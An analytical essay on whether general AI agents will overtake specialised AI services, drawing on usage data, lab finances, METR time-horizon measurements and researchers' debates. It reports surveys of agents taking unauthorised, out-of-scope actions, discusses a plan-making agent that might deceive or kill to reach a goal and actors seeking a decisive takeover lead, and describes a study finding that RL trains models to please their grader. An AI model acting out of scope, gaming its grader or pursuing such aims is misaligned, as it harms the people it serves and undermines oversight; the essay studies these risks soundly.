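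Records of use are better evidence than managers' impressions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which is roughly what Drexler meant by monitoring.

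In most of these cases, people gave the AI only a little independence. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in some way in about 73% of the agents' actions, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, though Anthropic could not see everything that happened in its customers' systems. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds.

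Software accounted for nearly half of these actions, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Coding is unusually easy to delegate because programmers can test code before release and restore an earlier version if it fails. Demand in software is strong. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But we can't assume that hospitals or banks will delegate work to AI as quickly.

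By summer 2026, many programmers let AI run commands without approving each one. Almost half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, as Branwen would have predicted. Anthropic responded by having a separate classifier, whose only job is to block dangerous actions, supervise the general agent. Drexler could fairly count that classifier as a specialised service.

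### Failures, reliability and liability

Agents often do things that nobody authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey in which 29% of 202 technology and security leaders reported a measurable impact on their organisation. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that half of more than 380 security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action within the past year. According to Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl*, 31% of 685 chief information officers in eight countries said an agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers. Companies that sell security or management software commissioned or ran these surveys, so they had an interest in finding problems.

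Even if the surveys accurately report the percentage of firms with at least one incident, a firm can't decide from that whether to review its agents' work without also knowing how many jobs the agents did and how large the losses were. Suppose a firm gives its agents 10,000 jobs a year and each job has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong. The firm then has a 63% chance of at least one failure that year. Reviewing every job at $100 would cost $1 million and prevent, on average, one error. That would be worthwhile if the error cost $5 million, but not if it cost $10,000.

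Some expensive failures also consist of many small actions. Știrile ProTV reports on a drinks producer whose AI system mistook new holiday labels for a fault and kept ordering more production, until the company had several hundred thousand excess units. Each order might have looked fine to a person approving it, but someone watching the total would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

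Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think such problems will hold adoption back for a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that the transformative effects of AI will take decades, because inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of everyone's job. In a talk of the same name based on the paper, Narayanan stresses the gap between a model's test scores and a product that people can rely on.

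They and their colleagues later tried to measure that gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), which tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of its measures is consistency. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1.

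Both agents are 90% accurate, but the consistent one is much cheaper to supervise. Once a firm knows which tasks that agent fails, it can review only those ten jobs in every hundred, for $1,000. The inconsistent agent could fail any job, so the firm has to review all hundred, for $10,000. Slow progress on consistency therefore keeps reviewers employed even as accuracy rises. But the overall score in the paper leaves out how often agents break rules and how much harm they do, which determine whether a review is worth the money. The models it tested are also older than the best current ones.

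Liability raises the cost of each error. Raghu Nandakumara of the security firm Illumio told Help Net Security that regulators and courts consistently hold the organisation that deployed an agent responsible for what it does. Financial regulators in Britain and Australia expect firms to name a person accountable for AI outcomes. If a fine turns a $10,000 error into a $1 million one, human review that had cost more than it saved becomes worthwhile again, regardless of any change to the laws on developing frontier models.

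The evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about control better than their forecast about pace. As they predicted, many people have moved from doing work to supervising it, but the 70% who loosened their approval rules did so within a year. However, Infosecurity Magazine reports that firms had paused or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and that security was a major factor in nearly half of those cases. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the paper, accepts that agents are less reliable than their abilities suggest and that safety-critical fields adopt slowly, but denies that this makes the effects small. Adoption can be slow on average and still be very fast in software.

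Liability probably gives specialised systems an advantage where errors are expensive. The safest control is a short list of the systems, data and actions an agent may touch, enforced from outside the agent. This list is easy to write for a service that only transcribes calls, but much harder for a general agent, because its usefulness comes partly from taking steps that nobody listed in advance. Only about a quarter of the 1,100 decision-makers named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, which Nandakumara attributed to no one wanting to disrupt the workflow that made the agent useful.

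## Finding who pays for research on general agents and why

Even if customers want agents, somebody has to pay for the research that would make them general. Ngo's scenario depends on that funding lasting, perhaps for many years. The money can come from customers of today's products, from investors who expect a later system to be worth far more, and from governments. Founders who want to build a general agent for its own sake can also direct other people's money towards it.

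### Customers

Ngo pictured services and research on agents as separate activities. At Anthropic they have largely merged, because the company sells general models and agents and uses the income to develop the next ones. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Grandhi (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it would not necessarily lose that share of its revenue, since many customers would keep using the old ones. But customers could also move to a rival, and many have no long-term contract.

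The share of operating costs that revenue covers is a rough measure of how far customers pay for research. The 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The latest quarterly figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, for Anthropic and from Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, for OpenAI.

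| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $20.9 billion | 48% |

The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's third-quarter costs include a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit. OpenAI's costs leave out stock pay, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) put at $2.6 billion. Including stock pay would lower OpenAI's share to about 43%.

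Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this is a poor measure of the cost of research. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explained that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and the value of those notes rose as Anthropic became more valuable.

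Investors paid for most of Anthropic's work a year ago, but customers now pay for nearly all of it. This counts against Drexler's claim that economic competition doesn't require general agents. But he meant agents with open-ended, self-directed goals, and there is no sign that businesses are paying for those. They are paying for general agents that do bounded jobs, which is the kind Ngo's milder scenario requires.

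Drexler allowed for one commercial route to the more dangerous kind of agent. He thought it possible, or even likely, that people would build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, and he considered this a particularly difficult problem.

### Investors

OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) described the company as far from profitable, and its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Fortune reported in December that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* put its November fundraising at $11 billion, which would cover about one quarter's loss and was the first part of a round of up to $20 billion.

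Anthropic has raised money much faster than it has spent it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its first sale of shares to the public, in November, and private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised more than $107 billion (WKNO, *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO*, 2026).

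The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic roughly breaks even, so investors who pay that much presumably expect its later products to earn far more. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI. Drexler also expected AI to automate its own development, so this plan isn't necessarily a bet on general agents, but Anthropic is attempting it with general models.

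Some investors have a more ordinary motive, which is that the labs they fund are also their customers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud computing by 2036. At a hypothetical profit margin of 30%, that spending would earn Amazon $33 billion, enough to recover the $13 billion and the further $20 billion even if its Anthropic shares became worthless. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models and compete with it.

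A supplier can therefore have good reason to fund a lab without believing that general agents will overtake specialised services. The arrangement is also fragile, because if Anthropic's customers left, the company's shares would lose value just as it became less able to pay its cloud bills.

### Companies that start with research

Investors' belief in a future system is easier to see when they fund companies with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by AlphaGo project leader David Silver, and AMI Labs, co-founded by Yann LeCun, each raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

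These rounds add up to about $5 billion. In February 2026, Waymo, the driverless-car company, raised $16 billion, about three times as much, for a single specialised application. The sums in medicine are smaller. OpenEvidence, whose product did very well in one of the comparisons of clinical tools, raised $250 million in January.

LeCun's company may not belong on the side of general agents, since he co-wrote the paper arguing for specialisation. On these figures, investors seem more willing to back a specialised product than pure research. But general AI attracts the most money when it already has customers. Anthropic's offering, for example, was more than six times as large as Waymo's round.

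### Governments and the hope of a decisive lead

Direct government funding of the leading labs has been small by comparison. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agents for national-security work. The four contracts total at most $800 million, or about 9% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic alone spent on computation in the first half of 2026.

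Governments might spend far more if officials thought a general agent would put its owner permanently ahead. Drexler expected services to come first, so he thought people would have time to build strong defences with them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, questioned whether they would have that time, since somebody could combine services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as this became possible. Dai argued that many people would have a compelling motive to do so if a quickly built agent might let its owner take over the world before the defences were ready.

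Shah suspected Drexler would say that such an agent could not take over because it would not be much more capable than everyone else's services. Dai replied that, if so, Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences against agents at such length. Shah agreed that the point was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

Dai's argument seems more convincing, because people decide what to fund based on what they believe, even if they are wrong. Suppose a government would pay $10 trillion to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, and thinks there is a 1% chance that its own research programme would make the difference. It then has reason to spend up to $100 billion on the programme, or up to $1 billion if it thinks the chance is only one in 10,000. So even if Drexler is almost certainly right about what agents can do, someone would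 still fund the research.

The argument is weaker as a reason to choose agents over services. Shah pointed out that people might also try to take over the world with services alone, so the hope of a lead favours agents only if the sponsor expects an agent to succeed before services do. Some officials have expected this. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The recommendation is evidence of the motive, but not that any money was spent.

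Companies have a milder version of the same motive. Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But no lead has been decisive so far. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter and OpenAI's by roughly 50%, although Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had lost ground then.

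### Founders' missions

A mission rarely supplies much money, but it can affect how long a company keeps spending other people's money on research. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent trust elects most of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so other shareholders who wanted Anthropic to cut research and pay dividends could not outvote them.

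The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) took a sceptical view of the mission, noting that the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus but Anthropic gives no assurance of achieving it. The voting rules are better evidence than the wording because they would still matter in a dispute. But they protect the founders' choices rather than research itself, so the founders could also use them to slow research down.

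### How labs divide their computation

How a lab divides its spending on computing power shows how much it is investing in later systems. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models.

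Anthropic's accounts give a newer split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated how the company used its computation in the first half of each year:

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

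The last category rose from about 52% of the total to 66% as revenue grew, so research took a larger share of a much larger budget. Some of this spending is not research, because Anthropic's employees also use Claude for other work. The accounts also do not separate experiments from final training runs. Anthropic had fewer computers than it needed to meet demand, and with more it might have spent a larger share on customers.

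### How long research could continue without new capital

The basic calculation divides a company's reserves by the amount it loses each year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June. In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83, which brings in about $79 billion, and the private sales add $26 billion. Ignoring fees and any spending since June, the total is $237 billion.

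Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, or about $2.3 billion a year. The reserves will not last the century or more that this rate implies, because the company has agreed to buy far more computing power than it uses now. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put its total commitments at about $895 billion.

Tom's Hardware expects the company's five largest computing contracts to cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full. In the first half of 2026, costs other than computation took about half of revenue. If that share holds and revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the company will have $34 billion a year for computation, which is $69 billion less than the contracts' average yearly cost.

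| Assumption | Yearly shortfall | How long $237 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter losses continue | $2.3 billion | About 100 years |
| Five contracts at full cost, revenue flat | $69 billion | 3.4 years |
| The same, after cancelling the SpaceX contract | $32 billion | 7.4 years |
| Five contracts at full cost, revenue doubles | $35 billion | 6.8 years |

Without the November share sales, the second case would give only 1.9 years. Anthropic's revenue would need to roughly triple to pay for all five contracts.

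These figures are rough because costs will rise gradually as suppliers deliver, and the estimate leaves out several smaller contracts. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX contract, worth about $37 billion a year, at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it uses their computers. Cutting research would save less than it seems, since Anthropic would still be paying for much of the computing power. If customers did not need that capacity, researchers could use it at little extra cost.

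The same calculation for OpenAI would require its cash balance as well as its losses. Dividing its reserves by its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion a quarter would give only a rough estimate, because that loss is not the same as the cash it spends.

### How money could favour services instead

Investors could lose patience and demand profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Without the $5.9 billion cost of computation for training, research and internal use, it would have had a profit of about $5.2 billion. A company under pressure could postpone its next model and adapt its current one for particular industries. Grandhi reported that Anthropic was already expanding into life sciences, healthcare, finance and law. A company that postponed its next model to do this would look much more like Drexler's collection of services, although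 the services would all run on a general model.

Investors became more nervous in autumn 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, some of them cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Investors still bought the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had originally proposed. The founders can use their votes to stop shareholders from changing the company's plans, but they could not make anyone buy new shares if that demand disappeared.

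Cheap copies could remove the return on research even if investors stayed patient. A rival can train a model on a leading model's answers for much less than the original research cost, then charge less for it. Suppose a lab releases a new model every six months and copies eliminate its profit as soon as they appear. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about $10.8 billion after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, or $1.8 billion a month. At that rate, a model would need to stay ahead for about 3.3 months to cover $5.9 billion of computation for research. If copies appeared after two months, the lab would recover only $3.6 billion.

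Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggested that these probably included labs training models on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, so these labs may have brought in substantial revenue before Anthropic cut them off. Price pressure has been modest so far. Nolan reported that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3.5% of that quarter's revenue.

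Copying would only partly help specialised systems, because the copies are themselves general models. It would make existing general models cheaper to adapt but leave less money to develop better ones. If the leading labs then cut their research, the copiers would have nothing newer to copy, and developers of specialised services would have more time to meet needs that general agents might otherwise have met.

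## Judging whether general agents need new scientific ideas

The cost of the research depends partly on what researchers still have to discover. In Ngo's scenario, basic research on general agents continues while services spread, as if agents needed an idea that services don't. Drexler explicitly claimed that they do. If he was right, agents can overtake services only after someone has that idea, which could take decades. But if developers can make an agent by connecting and enlarging existing systems, agents and services should arrive at nearly the same time.

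### The dispute over breakthroughs

In 2019, Drexler wrote that AGI "calls for conceptual breakthroughs", both to build it and to use it safely, and that comprehensive services do not. Services would grow out of ordinary development as people automated one step after another. A unified agent would need all the same abilities, plus the ability to develop new ones, in a single self-modifying system. He thought such an agent looked simple only because people had stopped thinking about its complicated parts.

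Wei Dai looked at the sections Shah thought supported this claim and found mostly arguments that agents would not come before services, and almost nothing to show that they would come later. The closest thing to a reason for a later arrival was that an agent's abilities all have to be integrated, and Dai asked why that should add much difficulty.

Shah argued more specifically that every training method in 2019 produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to get very long-term planning out of any of them. It seemed much easier to connect several bounded services. His example was a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and returns a plan, joined to a plan executor, which takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Each has a bounded job, but together they could take on long tasks in any field.

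Shah first said that this pair would not develop the intermediate aims that people fear in agents, such as gathering resources or deceiving anyone who might interfere. Dai asked what would prevent it. If someone in a hurry removed the step that makes plans readable to people, then asked for a cure for cancer, the plan could still involve deceiving people, or even killing them. Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". The aims would now be in the plan instead of the service, which he felt made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't say why. He also shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning was harder in some fundamental way, but said he didn't really know where it came from.

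Dai conceded less. He found it plausible that strategic planning would be one of the last services to arrive, but pointed out that Drexler had not argued this. He still wanted to know why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to an executor and give both internet access. Shah answered that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal, and its aim would depend on the user's request.

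Dai was right about the engineering. OpenAI advises letting its large model Sol plan a coding job and the small Luna carry out the well-specified parts, which is very close to Shah's pair of a plan maker and an executor. Shah was right that such a system takes its goal from the request, but a general agent doesn't need a goal of its own, so a good enough plan maker and executor would qualify. In 2019 nobody had a plan maker that could handle an arbitrary request. Whether general agents need a breakthrough therefore depends mostly on where that ability came from.

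### How developers make today's agents

Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. At each point, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. A network that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a loss of 0.69. A network that can do physics is better at predicting the next line of a worked physics solution, so reducing the loss teaches it much besides grammar. A shorter stage of training on good answers and human preferences then teaches the network to follow instructions.

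The next stage is RL on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to, say, a mathematics problem, and a program marks them. If two of eight solutions are right, the average mark is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the right solutions and less likely to write what it wrote in the wrong ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that RL of this kind raised a model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% without human examples of how to reason.

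Reinforcement learning (RL) works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If its success rate is 25%, eight attempts have a 90% chance of including at least one right answer. If its success rate is one in 1,000, that chance is below 1%, and the model learns almost nothing from most problems. Training on prediction comes first because it raises the success rate enough for RL to work.

Developers then apply RL to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing the next command. This may happen hundreds of times before a test scores the final result. The training rule is much the same, but the scores are sparser. If a mathematics solution takes 5,000 tokens and a software job takes 500,000, the software job yields one score for 100 times as much text, and that score doesn't show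 which commands were good.

Finally, developers put software around the model. This software summarises earlier work when the text grows too long for the model to read at once, keeps notes in files, and starts further copies of the model with their own instructions. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while customers use it, and the notes partly make up for this.

### How METR measures time horizons

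METR's time horizons are the most widely cited measure of how far these steps have taken agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one, two and four hours, for example, give a task length of two hours. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

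p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the readings that METR had published by October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
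| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 determine its whole curve. Halving a 12-hour task about 3.4 times gives 70 minutes, so b is about 0.41. The curve predicts success on about 66% of attempts at a four-hour task and 33% at a 40-hour one. Predicted success reaches 95% only for tasks of about five minutes, but this figure is unreliable because Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

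The choice of success rate can also change the ranking. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. A firm might prefer Opus 4.6 if it can check the work and try again, and Gemini 3.1 Pro if it can't.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

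Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. This fits METR's previous estimate of one doubling every 129 days, which would turn 12 hours in February into 40 hours by about September, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use.

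These figures are much better evidence that agents are improving quickly than that they can do a week of somebody's job. METR's human testers have little background in each task, like a new hire, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the tasks include penalties for mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative sample. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is little evidence of reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems.

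The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January, METR (2026) wrote that revising its suite had highlighted the importance of defining which tasks it should represent. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. METR did find similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

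### New ideas and enlargement

Progress on this measure sped up after 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, estimates that the measure grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. METR's new tasks may explain part of the increase in its estimate, but most observers think there was also a real change around then, and they disagree about what it was.

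Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, attributes gains to reasoning models, which were produced by reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable problems, and calls them a breakthrough in training. Marcus attributes much of the more recent gains to code interpreters, automatic checks and the software around the model. *METR Time Horizons* emphasises how much computation developers use for RL, and predicts that growth will slow once RL takes up a sizable share of their total computation.

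That prediction follows from the limit on RL's share of a lab's computation. If a lab triples its total computation in a year and raises RL's share from 2% to 20%, its RL computation grows thirtyfold. After that the share can rise at most fivefold more, so RL computation must soon slow to the growth rate of the total. The slowdown was predicted for 2026 or 2027. It had not appeared in METR's November figures, which could mean that RL's share was still rising, or that other improvements had made up for slower growth in RL computation.

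Most of the ideas behind general agents are old. Claude Shannon measured how well people could predict English text in 1951, and Ronald Williams published the basic rule for reinforcing successful attempts in 1992. Using larger networks and more data scaled up existing methods, though this was expensive and the results were uncertain. Training on longer tasks with tools extended the same methods, and much of the surrounding software is ordinary engineering. The best candidate for a new idea is the discovery that a large enough text predictor learns to reason at length and correct itself when trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. That seems to be a breakthrough, but it was a surprising result from known methods and required no new theory of agency.

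Drexler was therefore partly right that agents needed something new, but services needed it too. The first reasoning models were services by any definition, since they answered questions in a chat window, and the same training later made them better at working alone. Drexler had anticipated this possibility in his report, where he pointed out that anyone who assumes a machine learning breakthrough for agents could just as well assume it for services.

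This changes Ngo's scenario more than it refutes it. The same model now underlies both services and agents, so research on agents continues for as long as anyone wants better services. But an agent built on the same model as the best services is unlikely to arrive while those services are still far behind it. Its main advantage would be over specialised systems that don't use the model. A separate line of research could still overtake everything else only if the labs' present method fails to produce general agents and a different method succeeds.

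### Barak on prediction as the main source of intelligence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives a reason to expect one shared foundation. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he argues that training on fixed data to make predictions is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He compared the predictor underneath GPT-3.5 to a forklift and said it took 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter on top to make it a useful chatbot.

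The way RL works supports his view, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. If he is right, agency is fairly easy to add once the predictor exists, and agents probably wouldn't need a long research programme of their own.

But the 99.9% figure is out of date. It described a chatbot from before reasoning models, and labs have since spent far more on RL. DeepSeek's jump from 15.6% to 71% is also too large to call the later training a light adapter, even if the model already had much of the knowledge. Barak's view still seems right about where most of an agent's knowledge comes from, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of how an agent becomes able to finish a week's work.

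### Researchers who expect a different method to win

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data would soon run short and that an agent that learns by imitating people cannot get far beyond what people know. An agent trained to imitate the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have explained it by Newton's mechanics. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously from their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a person's opinion of its advice.

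"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. This is strong evidence for learning from experience, but also for starting from human work. Developers of general models have since combined the two in much the same way, and the resulting agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That result counts heavily against the idea that systems built on human text cannot produce new knowledge.

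Silver and Sutton's method also needs a source of rewards. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. An agent that learned only from experience would face the same difficulty without the head start from human text. Silver and Sutton's strongest remaining point is about continual learning, because current models mostly rely on notes instead.

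Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models will not become general agents and that researchers will eventually find a fairly simple learning method resembling the one in the human cortex. He reasons that some method must be capable of inventing language, science and industry without an earlier civilisation to imitate, because people did so. He thinks this method will need surprisingly little computing power, and guesses that once it does anything impressive, 30 person-years of work or less could take it to superintelligence.

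Of the versions of Ngo's scenario that are still possible, this is the closest to the original. General models would be used throughout the economy while a small group worked on something else, and that group's agents would then overtake the general models very quickly.

The best reply is that people have repeatedly said some ability was beyond language models in principle, and then a larger model or more RL produced it. Not long ago, working for a whole day was one such ability. Byrnes can answer that none of this tests his claim, which is about learning a new field over months and building on it. That is fair, but his theory also predicts very few visible signs before the new method works, so another year without signs is little evidence against it. A better test is whether an agent that takes notes can master a subject absent from its training and keep improving for months. If it can,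 there is much less reason to think agents need a new method.

Yann LeCun wants AI to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen after each possible action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that this model predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every detail. A driving system, for example, needs to predict where other cars will be, but not how each leaf will move. The AI would then search for the actions with the best predicted outcome. V-JEPA 2, a system that LeCun and colleagues at Meta built in 2025, learned from over a million hours of video. After further training on under 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

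LeCun also argues that language models are limited because small errors accumulate. If each step is 95% reliable and no mistake can be undone, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. But reasoning models do undo mistakes. If a model catches and repairs half of them, the success rate rises to 60%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 90%. The growth in time horizons suggests that models have become much better at repairing mistakes. This reply to LeCun is strongest for text and code, where a model can run a test and try again. It is weak for physical work, where some mistakes can't be undone, such as a robot dropping a glass. LeCun may well be right about physical work even if general agents take over most cognitive work without his method.

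### Whether strong training keeps a system on its task

If ordinary training can produce general agents, the goals it gives them matter more. Drexler was optimistic about those goals. He argued that optimising a system for one task limits what else it can do, just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. Abilities the task doesn't need use up resources, so strong optimisation removes them. Highly optimised components, he wrote, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". For this to hold, he said, the objective has to be limited in space, time and scope, and training has to penalise the system for using resources and causing side effects.

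He also denied that RL normally produces systems that seek reward. In his view, reward is a signal that the training process uses to adjust a system, and the system need not value it. When DeepMind trained one system on many Atari games, for example, researchers had to keep rescaling the scores because points were not worth the same in every game.

Højmark and colleagues tested something close to this denial in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted. This is strong evidence that RL can teach a model to please its grader, but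 weaker evidence about the models that customers use, because those also receive safety training.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework which predicts that, when the amount of computation is fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

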